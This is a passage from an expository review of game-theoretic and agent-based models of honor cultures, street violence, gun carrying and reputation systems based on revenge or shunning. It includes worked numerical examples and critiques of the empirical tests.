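Nowak and colleagues compare the cycle to the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey. Rabbits multiply when foxes are scarce. Foxes then multiply because they have plenty to eat, until rabbits become scarce and the foxes starve. In this comparison, the aggressive agents are the rabbits and the honor agents are the foxes, because honor agents increase after aggressive agents do and decline after they have gone.

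Without aggressive agents, honor agents decline only because rational agents do even better and replace them. The comparison to foxes and rabbits leaves out the rational agents. Foxes decline without rabbits because they have nothing to eat, but honor agents don't live off aggressive agents and are safer without them.

The three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which aggressive agents displace rational agents, honor agents displace aggressive agents, and rational agents displace honor agents. A rational agent that gives up loses reputation, which invites more attacks, so aggressive agents gradually wear it down. An honor agent builds a reputation that deters attackers, so it can recover its strength while aggressive agents keep fighting.

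For the third step, Nowak and colleagues say only that honor agents are less useful once aggressive agents are gone. One likely reason is that honor agents occasionally start fights themselves. When an honor agent attacks another honor agent, neither backs down and both lose strength. A rational agent in the same position gives up if it seems weaker, and loses little. Giving up damages its reputation, but this does it less harm when few aggressive agents are left to take advantage.

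The two descriptions are mathematically more similar than they look. Suppose each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to the share of the strategy it displaces minus the share of the strategy that displaces it. If the population is 50 percent aggressive, 20 percent honor and 30 percent rational, the growth rates are 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for aggressive agents, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for honor agents and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for rational agents. Aggressive agents decline once honor agents outnumber rational ones.

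Now let a be the number of aggressive agents per rational agent, and h the number of honor agents per rational agent. With a suitable change in the unit of time, the same assumption gives

rate of change of a = a(1 + a − 2h)

rate of change of h = h(2a − 1 − h).

When h is close to zero, a grows, as rabbits do without foxes, and when a is close to zero, h shrinks, as foxes do without rabbits. So the rock-paper-scissors game can be translated into a predator-prey system slightly more general than the textbook one, in which the rational agents appear only in the denominators of a and h. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that every game of this type can be translated this way, with one species fewer than there are strategies. Nowak and colleagues' comparison is therefore defensible as a description of the curves but misleading about their cause.

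Running the simulation without rational agents would show whether the predator-prey or the rock-paper-scissors description is right. If honor agents depend on aggressive agents as foxes depend on rabbits, the two should keep cycling. If the game is rock-paper-scissors, honor agents should take over and stay, because no remaining strategy can displace them. Interest agents might be an exception, but they do badly where the police rarely come. Nowak and colleagues removed honor agents, but that test can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict that aggressive agents will then win.

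There is also a general reason to expect that cycles require a third strategy. Rabbits and foxes can both become more numerous at the same time, but agents on a full grid compete for a fixed number of places. With only two strategies, the share of aggressive agents therefore determines the share of the others. If the change in that share depended only on its current value, it could rise or fall to a resting point, but it couldn't rise through 40 percent and later fall back through it. This isn't quite a proof for the simulation, where reputations, injuries and the positions of agents also depend on past events and could keep two strategies cycling.

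The cycle's implications for honor depend on which description is right. In the rock-paper-scissors version, honor cultures undermine themselves because they create a peace in which people who give in do better than people who fight. People who give in can also become more common in Berger and De Silva's model of property, but deterrence then recovers. On Nowak and colleagues' grid, the peace lasts only until the next aggressive cluster forms.

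### What follows from the way police calls work

An agent that calls the police loses more reputation than one that gives up, even if the police come. Nowak and colleagues justify this by saying that people take a call to the authorities as a sign that the caller will never fight. That is plausible in a prison or a neighborhood where people despise informers, but much less so in a dignity culture, where calling the police is normal and is weak evidence of what a person would do without them.

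The agents' strategies evolve during the simulation, but the rule by which they judge each other stays the same. They count every call to the police as weakness, even when nearly everyone on the grid is an interest agent. Interest agents may represent people from dignity cultures, but their neighbors still judge them by the standard of an honor culture.

The rule puts interest agents at a disadvantage where the police are ineffective. When they call and get no help, they lose a lot of strength, lose more reputation than agents that give up, and never learn to try something else. Many real people would call first and then fight or give in if nobody came, but none of the four strategies allows this.

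Where the police are effective, though, the same rule harms aggressive agents. Interest agents have poor reputations, so aggressive agents keep attacking them, and each time the police come, the attacker loses more strength than it would by losing a fight. Aggressive agents cannot learn to avoid these attacks, because they consider only whether a victim is likely to fight and win. The police in this model wear attackers down until they die rather than deterring them.

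With Zia's numbers, an attacker loses 0.02 of its strength when it beats an honor agent and 0.03 when the honor agent beats it. When it attacks an interest agent, it loses 0.04 if the police come and nothing if they don't. Police who come half the time therefore do an attacker as much harm, on average, as an honor agent who loses the fight. If they come more than three quarters of the time, they do more harm than any honor agent. So it isn't surprising that honor agents lose their advantage somewhere in the middle of the range, but the exact point must depend on how large the penalties are. Neither the 50 percent in Nowak and colleagues' results nor the 40 percent in the herding example is a measurement of real police forces.

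If aggressive agents could recognize and avoid interest agents, who call the police, effective policing would protect interest agents but might do little for anyone else. Aggressive agents could then survive by attacking rational agents, who give up without calling, so honor might be useful to rational agents even in a well-policed society. Assuming that attackers can recognize their targets, which is more realistic, could therefore raise the level of policing at which honor disappears, while a smaller penalty for calling the police might lower it.

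Two other assumptions favor the paper's conclusions. One is that agents know everyone's reputation, including the reputations of distant contacts, without any loss of payoff. In Berger and De Silva's model, even a small loss made deterrence more fragile. Nobody has shown how honor agents would do on the grid if aggressive agents lost some payoff by learning whom to avoid. The other is that the agents' behavior doesn't affect how well the police work. In reality, police are likely to be less effective where few victims call them and few witnesses talk, so an honor culture may help to preserve the weak policing that makes it useful.

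Nowak and colleagues varied the sizes of the effects, the amount of aggression, the speed of recovery and the network of contacts, and report that the results held up. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of a few numbers or of the grid. But they list no check that reverses the order of the penalties, so that calling the police damages reputation less than giving up does, and none in which attackers consider the risk of police action. They do list the model without reputation as a robustness check, but honor agents died out in it, so it does not show that the result is robust.

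### Evidence from outside the simulation

To connect the simulation with real countries, Nowak and colleagues compared the language of national constitutions with data from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. People had less confidence in the police and the justice system in countries where a larger share of the constitution's language concerned honor.

The correlation runs in the direction the model predicts, but the test is weak. Politicians and lawyers write constitutions, sometimes generations before the survey, so their vocabulary is only an indirect measure of whether a man would fight over an insult. Confidence in the police also differs from the probability that they come. People in an honor culture might distrust competent police because they consider it shameful to rely on them, so the honor culture could cause the distrust rather than the reverse. Almost any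 theory that links honor to weak institutions also predicts this correlation. Testing the model's more distinctive predictions, that honor collapses above a certain level of policing and rises and falls in cycles below it, would require data on the same communities over a long time.

Nowak and colleagues also argue that Western foreign policy strategies based on calculation and appeals to authority will fail in places with weak institutions unless the institutions improve first. This may well be good advice, but as a finding it mostly restates the simulation's rule that an unanswered call to the police is the most damaging form of non-resistance. Testing whether honor recedes when courts and police improve would require historical evidence.

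Still, the model addresses a more concrete question about institutions than most of its kind do. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) complains that researchers who simulate evolutionary games often choose strategies for their theoretical interest without connecting them to real cultures or institutions. He counts Nowak and colleagues among the few partial exceptions because they tie how people enforce cooperation to their circumstances.

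As of 2026, no independent replication of the model seems to have been published. Its five creators later worked with Karl Gruschow on a simulation of opportunists, who cheat unless they are forced to cooperate (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). Other researchers have built models of violence and reputation from different assumptions, which at least shows whether cycles depend on this model's rules.

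*Agent-based dynamics of criminal propensity* (Holland, Saynor and colleagues, 2026) follows the same agents throughout. Each has a propensity to commit crime, which changes as it deals with other agents and witnesses what they do to one another. The model builds on "bounded confidence" models of opinion, in which people move toward each other's views only if those views are already fairly close, and adds a pull toward each agent's own perception of its environment. Holland and colleagues prove that propensities stay within fixed limits and identify conditions under which they settle. In most of their simulations, however, the propensities kept oscillating.

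Cycles can therefore appear even without honor agents to hunt down the aggressive ones and rational agents to replace them. This makes Nowak and colleagues' cycle less surprising but real cycles harder to interpret. A town whose records showed violence rising and falling over several generations would fit either model. To tell the models apart, a historian would need to know whether the same people were becoming more and less violent or peaceful and violent people were replacing each other.

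## How can a violent minority draw peaceful people into violence?

On Nowak and colleagues' grid, an honor agent fights because that is its strategy for life. In a violent neighborhood, many people who fight would rather not, and gain nothing from the fight itself. Anderson (1994), in *The code of the streets*, describes such people in poor Black neighborhoods of American cities, where residents sort families into "decent" and "street". Most families are decent, but children from both kinds have to learn the same code, under which letting a slight pass invites more. A street-oriented youth makes toughness part of his identity, while a decent youth decides to look tough in public and may be polite and deferential at his part-time job.

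The sociologist Anderson traces the code to a lack of faith in the police and courts. Residents know that the police may not come when called, so they prepare to defend themselves.

The economist Dan Silverman turned this account into a game in *Street Crime and Street Culture* (2002). His model extends the logic of Kreps and Wilson's price-war game, where weak firms imitate tough ones, to a community in which anyone may meet anyone else.

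### Street, decent and weak

Silverman models a community with three types of people. Street types gain by attacking someone who does not resist. Decent types lose by being violent, whatever the other person does. Weak types cannot be violent at all. Nobody can see another person's type. In each period, everyone meets a random partner, and both choose at the same time whether to be violent or passive.

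If both people in an encounter are violent, the community hears about the violence with probability ρ (rho), which is higher where people are better connected. If either is passive, the community hears of no violence. It never learns who started a fight. A person's reputation is the community's estimate of how likely he is to be a street type, given his record and the reputations of those he has met.

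The weak types matter even though they make no decisions, because a violent encounter proves that neither person was weak. If there were no weak types and decent people always copied street types, a violent record would reveal nothing, and decent people would have no reason to acquire one.

### Why a decent person fights

Violence costs a decent person C, which includes the risk of arrest, and it does not reduce the harm his opponent does him. His only possible benefit comes later, if street types take him for one of their own and leave him alone. Let R be the value today of that protection. He gets it only if his opponent fights too and the community hears about it, so violence is worthwhile when

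(chance that the opponent fights) × ρ × R ≥ C.

If R is 10, ρ is 0.75 and C is 1, a decent person should fight anyone whose chance of fighting is at least 13 percent. He would lose 1 and gain nothing by attacking someone who is certain to be passive. He therefore prefers a dangerous opponent to a weak one, whereas a street type, who profits from the attack itself, prefers the weak one. Silverman interprets the decent person's preference as a form of honor. It arises in the model because bullying is a waste of effort for someone who only wants a reputation, not because anyone despises bullies.

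This result depends on what outsiders can see. Anderson describes boys who win respect by taking a jacket or sneakers from an easy victim. In the model, a decent type would have no reason to do this, because attacking someone who doesn't fight back sends no signal to outsiders. If outsiders could tell who had attacked whom, decent people might pick on the weak too. In Benard's experiment, however, a reputation for answering aggression deterred people better than a reputation for starting it, so picking on the weak might protect them less than retaliating would.

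### A street culture in numbers

To see how far violence can spread, Silverman simplifies the model so that everyone lives for two periods, youth and old age. Old people have no future to protect, so old decent types are always passive. In what he calls a street culture equilibrium, young street and decent types are violent toward everyone they meet. Old street types with no record of violence do not attack old people who have one.

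Suppose that of every 100 people, 27 are street types, 23 are decent and 50 are weak. An attack lowers a decent person's payoff by 100, and being violent lowers it by 1. A street type gains 1 by attacking a passive person, loses 1 as a passive victim, and loses 2 when both are violent. The community hears of three quarters of the encounters in which both are violent, and payoffs in old age count as much as payoffs in youth. These numbers are Silverman's, except that he has 25 street types, which puts his example exactly on the boundary where one of his conditions fails.

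That condition concerns whom street types attack. If G is the gain from attacking a passive person and L the extra loss from fighting a violent one, an attack is worthwhile if the chance of resistance is at most G/(G + L), which is 50 percent here. Among people with a violent record, 54 percent (27 out of 50) are street types, so an old street type without a record leaves them alone. Only 50 percent of the young fight, so he attacks them. The other two conditions are that a violent record must be worth acquiring for a young decent person even against the opponent least likely to fight, and for a young street type even against the opponent most likely to fight.

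Both hold in the example. Other people attack an old decent person in 38.5 percent of his encounters if he has no violent record and in 28.6 percent if he has one. Each attack does him a harm of 100, so the record is worth about 9.9 to him. The table shows what a young decent person can expect from violence against different opponents, at a cost of 1 in each case.

| Opponent | Chance that the opponent fights | Expected future benefit |
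|---|---|---|
| Old, with the least threatening record | 20% | 1.5 |
| Young | 50% | 3.7 |
| Old, with a violent record | 54% | 4.0 |

Of every 100 young people, all 50 who can fight therefore do so, compared with 27 if nobody cared about reputation. Decent people as a group gain nothing from this. If only street types fought, they would attack a decent person in 27 percent of his encounters. Even a decent person with a violent record is attacked slightly more often than that, because his record does not deter the young, who attack everyone. In the published version of the paper, Silverman (2004) likewise concludes that street reputations have some social benefits, but that the harm is greater once they draw in people with no direct gain from crime.

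Silverman proves that residents who mostly dislike violence often cannot settle on a more peaceful custom, unlike the herders in the valley. Under fairly mild assumptions about beliefs and strategies, if a street culture equilibrium exists, every equilibrium includes some violence by decent people. If only street types fought, a single violent encounter on a person's record would mark them as a street type for certain. That record would then earn more deference than it does when decent people fight too, so a decent person would have even more reason to get one.

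The condition on whom street types attack also limits how far this equilibrium can spread. The share of street types among fighters must be larger than the share of fighters in the population. If half the population fights, more than half of the fighters must be street types. Silverman notes that in other examples reputation can multiply participation by more than ten, but then fewer than one young person in ten fights. So this equilibrium does not show that a few predators can make most people in a peaceful community violent. Milder equilibria, in which decent people fight only opponents who look dangerous, may not have this limit.

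Making robbery more profitable can end a street culture. If street types gain enough from an attack, they stop sparing people who might fight back, so a violent reputation no longer deters anyone and loses its value. In the example, this happens once the gain from attacking a passive person reaches about 1.17. Better communication, by contrast, makes a violent reputation easier to acquire. It also makes such reputations more common and so less valuable, but the first effect is larger. A close-knit neighborhood where news travels fast is therefore more likely to support a street culture, although researchers usually expect close ties to reduce crime.

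### Police who may not come

Silverman's model includes a state. Weak enforcement lowers the cost of violence, because the police arrest fewer fighters, and raises the harm from an attack, because victims recover less of what they lose. In the example, young decent people stop fighting the least threatening opponents once the cost of violence rises above about 1.5 or the harm from an attack falls below about 67. If the authorities made good a third of the harm, they would therefore end the fully violent equilibrium, though decent people might still fight opponents who looked dangerous. The one-third figure, too, depends on invented payoffs.

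A neighborhood can have both regular patrols and a street culture, because each resident cares about whether the police will help in his own case. Anderson reports that time in prison can improve a young man's standing on the street, so arrests may also deter violence less than a legislator would expect.

Silverman does not think weak policing alone explains the violence. In US surveys from 1997 to 2001, people in households with incomes below $15,000 suffered over 60 percent more violent crime than those in richer households, but somewhat less property crime. Weak policing should encourage both kinds of crime. The model can account for the difference because a fight in front of witnesses builds a reputation, while a burglary does not.

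### Does looking tough keep anyone safe?

In *I Ain't Gonna Let No One Disrespect Me*, Stewart, Schreck and Simons (2006) found that adolescents who endorsed the street code later reported more victimization, the opposite of what we would expect if a street reputation protected them. Researchers interviewed 720 African American adolescents in Iowa and Georgia at ages 10 to 13 and again two years later. The association held after controlling for earlier victimization, the adolescents' own violence and their friends' violence. It was strongest in the most violent neighborhoods, where protection should be most valuable.

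Silverman's model can partly accommodate the findings of Stewart and colleagues, because they measured attitudes, not reputations, and the model's young fighters get no protection until they are older. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that looking tough makes a teenager safer in the short run. Some teenagers may adopt the code because they wrongly believe it works. That cannot happen in any equilibrium of Silverman's model, because everyone in it correctly judges what a reputation is worth.

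Moule and Fox (2021) also report only a modest link between belief in the code and offending, even for violent offenses, in *Belief in the Code of the Street and Individual Involvement in Offending*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). Silverman's model would predict a weak link, because his decent types fight without approving of it.

### Honor in German classrooms

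Surveys of school classes let researchers compare young people who hold the same beliefs but have different peers. Third-party enforcement in schools is limited because teachers cannot watch every corridor. Windzio and Baier used data on 26,284 pupils, about 15 years old, in 1,365 classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. The pupils rated their agreement with statements about masculine honor, such as that a real man is willing to hit someone who speaks badly of his family. They also reported whether they had intentionally hit or kicked another pupil, or extorted money or belongings, in the previous semester. Sixteen percent reported at least one of these acts.

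Windzio and Baier found that pupils who endorsed honor were more likely to have been violent. Pupils in classes where endorsing honor was common were also more likely to have been violent than pupils with the same personal views in other classes. But personal views made less difference in those classes. In low-honor classes, pupils one standard deviation above the average in personal honor were 7.9 percentage points more likely to have been violent than pupils one standard deviation below it. In high-honor classes, the difference was 5.8 points.

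Windzio and Baier interpret the smaller gap as deterrence. They borrow a strategy called prober-retaliator from a 1973 model of animal conflict by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. A prober-retaliator occasionally tests an opponent with an attack, keeps attacking if the opponent is passive, and stops if the opponent hits back. Where many classmates are ready to hit back, testing them to gain status becomes too risky.

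The gap would also shrink if peaceful pupils in high-honor classes became more violent, as Silverman's model predicts. Windzio and Baier's estimates, which control for family background, type of school and other risk factors, suggest that the gap shrank mostly for this reason. They imply that a one-point rise in a class's average honor score, on a four-point scale, raises the odds of violence by about 80 percent for a pupil whose own score is one standard deviation below average. For a pupil one standard deviation above average, the odds hardly change. Deterrence may have offset a rise in violence among the pupils who endorsed honor, but it did not make them less violent than similar pupils in other classes.

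Each pupil answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether a class changed its members or violent pupils ended up in the same classes. Also, when Windzio and Baier analyzed boys separately with all the controls, the effect of personal honor no longer weakened by a statistically significant amount. Since theories of honor are mainly about men and boys, this is a serious gap in the evidence for either interpretation.

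They also expected more violence in classes where honor was unevenly distributed, because pupils looking for status would find more easy victims there, but inequality in honor had no significant effect.

They also calculated how the probability of violence would change if a pupil's own honor score and the class average rose together. At the highest class average in the data, about one point above the overall average, the predicted probability is 27 percent. For deterrence to bring it back down to 16 percent, both scores would have to be 2.73 points above average. The scale ends 1.96 points above average, so even a class in which every pupil fully agreed with every statement would score too low.

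### Guns, fear and violence that outlasts its cause

Peaceful people can also arm themselves without thinking about their reputation. *The Demand for Protection and the Persistently High Rates of Gun Violence* (Evans and Kotowski, 2022) models people who decide whether to carry a gun before they know whom they will meet. Nobody else needs to know that a person is armed, so the gun does not have to deter anyone. The fear of meeting someone else with a gun still spreads.

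Each person in the model has two motives. The protective motive is what he gains or loses by being armed in a dangerous encounter, where he meets an armed person who turns aggressive. The criminal motive is what he gains or loses by being armed in any other encounter. Suppose someone gains 10 from having a gun in a dangerous encounter and loses 1 from having it in any other. He carries a gun once more than 1 in 11 of his encounters are dangerous. If armed people turn aggressive three quarters of the time, the share of dangerous encounters passes 1 in 11 when about 12 percent of the population is armed. Others then have one more armed person to fear, because they can't tell why he carries a gun and he may turn aggressive himself.

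In Evans and Kotowski's numerical example, most people are averse to guns, and fewer than 2 percent have both motives to carry one. The average criminal value of a gun is negative because most people would rather be unarmed when others are unarmed. The table applies their formula to a community where the average criminal value rises slightly and then falls, while the average protective value stays at −0.1.

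| Stage | Average criminal value of a gun | Share who carry one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | −0.95 | 4% |
| Shock | −0.90 | 36% |
| Shock reversed | −0.95 | 35% |
| Further fall | −1.10 | 28% |
| Still further | −1.15 | 1% |

A rise of 0.05 in the criminal value sets off the increase in the carry rate, and reversing that rise has almost no effect, because by then people are carrying guns because others do. The carry rate collapses only when the criminal value falls below about −1.12, a drop more than four times as large as the rise. Most people who carried guns in the meantime would have been happier if everyone had stopped, but none of them wanted to stop alone.

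Although most people who carry guns want protection, the carry rate responds more strongly to changes in guns' value for crime than in their value for protection. When 36 percent of people are armed, a person meets an armed aggressor in 27 percent of encounters. A gun's protective value matters only in those encounters, while its value for crime matters in the other 73 percent. Evans and Kotowski therefore see more promise in making guns less useful to criminals than in reducing the need for protection, though they caution that the model leaves out what each policy would cost.

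Evans and Kotowski developed the model to explain murders of Black males aged 15 to 24 in the United States, nearly all of which now involve guns. The shock they have in mind is the crack cocaine trade of the 1980s, whose dealers sold in the open and guarded their territory with guns. Neighbors outside the trade then began to carry guns too. They cite a 2017 survey of 345 young adults in Chicago, in which a third carried guns and 93 percent of the carriers gave self-protection as a reason.

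Evans and other economists had earlier compared murder rates in 57 metropolitan areas before and after crack arrived, with Black men over 35 as the comparison group. Among Black males aged 15 to 24, murders had doubled about ten years after its arrival and were still 50 percent higher after 17 years. The model predicts this kind of persistence. But there are no good long-term data on how many of these young males carried guns, and crack may have done other lasting damage, for instance to families or to trust in the police, that would also have kept murders high.

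## Why do some communities rely on revenge and others on shunning?

In the models so far, people who cannot count on the police fight, give in or arm themselves. Real communities can also spread the word about a cheat and stop dealing with him. Otto contrasts the Pashtun tribes, whose code demands violent revenge for dishonesty, with Chinese clans, which historically shut offenders out of future dealings, and Quechua farming communities, which relied on norms of mutual obligation. If gossip and exclusion can also keep order, weak courts alone cannot explain honor cultures.

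### What a reputation records

Shunning requires a cooperation-based reputation, a record of whether a person has cooperated or cheated. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modeled this record as an "image score". According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, the score is the number of times someone has helped others, and people who consult it can spot free-riders before dealing with them. Whether a good score is worth earning depends on population size, how reliably people learn each other's scores and how many future encounters they will have.

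Honor requires a punishment-based reputation, a record of whether a person has punished those who wronged him. This record doesn't include how he treats people who have done him no harm.

Shunning hurts only people who want to keep dealing with the group. It can ruin a dishonest trader, but a thief from the next valley loses little when his victims refuse to trade with him. Revenge can hurt the thief too, but it may also drive away good partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* points out that a good partner may fail to return a favor because of a mistake, an injury or a lack of resources. If he can easily find other partners, he may leave a punitive one for someone more forgiving. Revenge should therefore be less attractive where people have many partners to choose from.

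### How each record supports cooperation

*Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) puts both kinds of reputation into the same game. In each period, everyone in a large group meets a random partner and plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Here, cooperating means contributing to a joint project. Each contribution produces R, which the two share equally, and takes c from the contributor, where c varies from person to person. Each player can then punish the other by giving up k to inflict harm h.

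Suppose R is 1.5 and c is 1. If both players contribute, each gains 0.5. If only one does, he loses 0.25 and his partner gains 0.75. If neither does, both get 0. A player can also avoid the project altogether. He then loses 0.25, the same as if he had been cheated, and his partner gets 0, but this doesn't count as cheating.

In a group with a cooperation-based reputation, people contribute when their partner has a good record, avoid those with a bad one, and never punish. Contributing is worthwhile for anyone whose cost satisfies

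c ≤ (1 + dG) × R/2,

where d is the discount factor and G is the share of people who contribute. R/2 is what a player gets back from his own contribution. The rest is the value of a good name to someone on the borderline, who will receive another R/2 next period if he meets a contributor.

With a punishment-based reputation, contributing earns a person no credit. People contribute only to known punishers, and only if c ≤ R/2 + h, because otherwise they would rather take the punishment. They cheat everyone else. A victim should then punish if

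k ≤ [dG/(1 − dG)] × R/2,

where G is now the share of people who contribute when they face a punisher. Each of them is worth R/2 to a man with a reputation for punishing and nothing to a man without one.

In Fouka and Schläpfer's illustration, R is 1.5 and h is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth sacrificing up to about 1.56 to punish a cheat, although the victim lost only 0.75 to the cheating. Someone who saw one such act of revenge would think it excessive, but it secures contributions from later partners.

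The next table applies their formulas to the same illustration. It gives the chance that a person contributes in any one encounter.

| Discount factor | Cooperation-based reputation | Punishment-based reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 67% |

Cooperation-based reputation does better among patient people and collapses below a discount factor of about 0.72. Fouka and Schläpfer are inconsistent on this point. They first say that punishment does better when discount factors are low, which matches the formulas, and then that it does better when discount factors are high. They use the second claim to explain why honor is common among herders, who live far apart and meet rarely. But people who meet rarely wait longer for the next encounter, so they should discount it more. That would still favor punishment, but because discount factors are low rather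 than high.

Punishment also has an advantage in getting cooperation started. *The emergence and selection of reputation systems that drive cooperative behaviour* (Schläpfer 2018) starts from the observation that reputation supports cooperation only if enough people act on what they know about their partners. According to Fouka and Schläpfer's summary of the results, the two systems can evolve and coexist, but when everyone begins as a cheat, cooperation is likely to arise first with the help of a punishment-based reputation. The formulas suggest that this is because someone who shuns cheats in a population of cheats has nobody left to work with, so a good reputation brings almost no benefit. A punisher can get even selfish people to contribute if they know his record.

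This result suggests that honor may be an early stage that only some communities leave. It also makes Fouka and Schläpfer's assumption that a group can keep only one kind of record look too strict, since gossips can presumably remember both who cheated and who retaliated.

### When the two kinds of group meet

People sometimes meet partners from another group, whose individual reputations they don't know. If both groups keep cooperation-based records, they can still cooperate, because a person who cheats an outsider loses his good name at home. Two honor cultures, which keep punishment-based records, can also cooperate. Each person punishes outsiders who cheat him in order to look tough to his own people, and outsiders contribute because they expect to be punished if they cheat.

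Cooperation between the groups fails when one tracks who cooperates and the other tracks who punishes. Members of the cooperation-based group have no reason to punish cheating, since punishing doesn't improve their standing at home. Members of the punishment-based group can therefore cheat them without being punished, and cheating doesn't hurt their standing at home either. As a result, everyone in the punishment-based group cheats, even those who readily contribute among their own people.

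Members of the cooperation-based group sometimes contribute when they meet the punishment-based group, but only out of fear. If four fifths of the punishment-based group are ready to inflict a harm of 0.5, contributing is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.15. The punishment-based group never contributes in these meetings, so the overall rate of cooperation is half of what two punishment-based groups would achieve. If people can choose whom they meet, everyone in the cooperation-based group avoids the other group. Sharing gossip between the groups doesn't help, because the punishment-based group learns who is honest but has no reason to treat honest people better.

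People in this model do not differ by nature in how violent or honest they are. But the game is about joint projects, which people can decline to join, so it fits trade and employment better than theft, where a herder has no such choice.

### Tests on immigrants and ethnic groups

Fouka and Schläpfer use folklore from a catalog covering roughly 1,000 societies, because no dataset records which kind of reputation a society keeps. They calculate the share of story motifs tagged with words such as "revenge", "punishment" and "retaliation". This is a loose measure, since a story about a king's justice or an angry god could also count.

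They first used the European Social Survey, which asked people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2016 whether they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination. About 23,900 respondents were children of immigrants, and they were more likely to say yes if the share of revenge motifs differed more between their parents' country and the country they lived in. They estimate that a person of Egyptian origin is about 4 percentage points more likely to feel discriminated against in Britain than in Greece. Revenge motifs are about as common in Greece as in Egypt, but much rarer in Britain.

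As the model predicts, the pattern appeared only when the parents' country had more revenge motifs than the host country. Differences in motifs about violence or cheating did not predict discrimination, which counts against the simpler explanation that Europeans avoid people from violent or dishonest cultures. The pattern also held with controls for religion, income, distance and language.

Support was weaker from two other measures of revenge culture, one based on summaries of ethnographic accounts and the other on a survey of people's willingness to take revenge. When Fouka and Schläpfer entered all three measures together, in a smaller sample, the estimate for folklore fell almost to zero and the ethnographic measure was the strongest. That may mean only that ethnographers describe revenge customs better than folktales do. A larger gap is that the model predicts that one group cheats and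 the other withdraws. The survey data on discrimination record only a feeling, and none of the data show immigrants or their children cheating anyone.

The second test covers ethnic groups in Africa and Asia. It pairs the group that dominates a country's government with each group excluded from power, and records the years in which the two fought a conflict that killed at least 25 people. Pairs that differed more in revenge motifs fought more often. Predicted risk was lowest for pairs in which both groups had many such motifs, which fits the idea that honor cultures can deter each other.

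This evidence is more fragile than the evidence on discrimination. In the first estimate, a one standard deviation larger difference in motifs is associated with a 0.25 standard deviation increase in the likelihood of conflict, and the result is only marginally significant. As Fouka and Schläpfer add controls, the sample shrinks by almost half and the estimate more than quadruples. In one check with only 550 observations, the estimate reaches 354, which is impossible to take literally. A civil war over who controls the state is also very different from two strangers deciding whether to contribute to a project.

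Fouka and Schläpfer close by suggesting, without developing the idea, that courts affect the two kinds of reputation differently. Outside punishment reinforces a cooperation-based reputation because it adds to the penalty for cheating. It is less compatible with a punishment-based reputation because a victim has less reason to retaliate if the state punishes the offender for him. They see this as consistent with the observation that the rule of law is stronger where people rely on cooperation-based reputations. If they are right, honor may help keep courts weak, as it may help keep policing weak.

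### Patience, gossip and the belief in honor

To study why a society comes to rely on revenge or shunning, Otto models a game in which a truster decides whether to deal with a stranger and offers him a reward r for honesty. If the stranger is honest, he gets r and the truster keeps 1 − r. If he cheats, he gets 1 and the truster loses 1. The truster can then give up p to inflict a harm of P on him, and can tell a share g of the population what happened. A few people are amoral and always cheat.

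The smallest reward that keeps a normal stranger honest is

r* = (1 − P)(1 − d)/(1 − d + dg),

where d is again the discount factor. Without gossip or revenge, r* is 1, so the truster would have to give away the entire gain. Gossip is costly too, and Otto's formula for the best amount of it is

g* = [√(d(1 − d)(1 − P)) − (1 − d)]/d.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no revenge, the truster should inform about 22 percent of the population, which lowers the necessary reward to a third.

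Otto calls r* the degree of reciprocity a society needs, which is an unusual use of "reciprocity" because the reward is part of a single deal and the two people may never meet again. He finds that when honesty requires large rewards for reasons outside the model, gossip becomes more attractive because it is a cheaper way to keep people honest. Revenge becomes less attractive because each deal leaves the truster with less to protect.

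These formulas apply to what Otto calls generalized morality, the belief that people owe honesty to everyone. Under limited morality, people owe honesty only to their own group, and outsiders don't trust them. With n groups of equal size, limited morality replaces 1 − d with n(1 − d) in the formula for r*. Otto concludes that limited morality favors gossip, because a cheat whose own group has been warned can't find new partners outside it.

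Otto adds that this holds for sufficiently patient people, and his formulas imply that they must be quite patient. Without revenge, limited morality produces more gossip than generalized morality only if the discount factor is above about 0.85 with two groups, or 0.95 with ten. He also concludes that patience reduces gossip, because a patient person fears even slight damage to his reputation. Under generalized morality, patience reduces gossip only if the discount factor is above 0.8.

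For revenge, Otto derives an upper limit on what a victim would pay. Under generalized morality it is

p ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × [1 − r* − r*/(1 − P)].

Suppose revenge inflicts a harm of 0.3 and gossip is at its best level. With a discount factor of 0.9, a victim would accept a loss of up to about 2.9 to retaliate, nearly three times what he lost when the stranger cheated him. With a discount factor of 0.8, he would not accept any loss to retaliate. Revenge therefore requires patience, as it did in the herding example.

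Fouka and Schläpfer's formulas measure how much people cooperate under each system, while Otto measures how much effort people put into enforcing cooperation. This difference may explain why patience favored cooperation-based reputation in their formulas but seems to have the opposite effect in Otto's work. Patient people may gossip less precisely because a little gossip is enough to keep them honest.

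The limit on revenge applies only if people hold what Otto calls honor beliefs, that is, they think a decent person retaliates when someone wrongs him. They then conclude that a victim who doesn't retaliate is amoral and will never punish anyone, so they cheat him too. Under dignity beliefs, people infer nothing about a victim's character from his failure to retaliate, and the limit on p is zero. Revenge is therefore sustainable in this model only under honor beliefs, which Otto says he takes as given.

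Both beliefs confirm themselves. Where people expect decent victims to retaliate, decent victims do, and only amoral ones don't. Nobody retaliates where it isn't expected, so people there can't infer anything about a victim's character from restraint. Like other equilibrium accounts of honor, the model explains how these beliefs last but not how they began, so it leaves open why some communities came to think badly of people who don't take revenge.

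Other models don't include a moral belief. In Berger and De Silva's game, owners who fight can spread even though nobody considers yielding immoral. A belief in honor may help sustain revenge, but Otto's result doesn't show that revenge requires one.

### Tests on old and new societies

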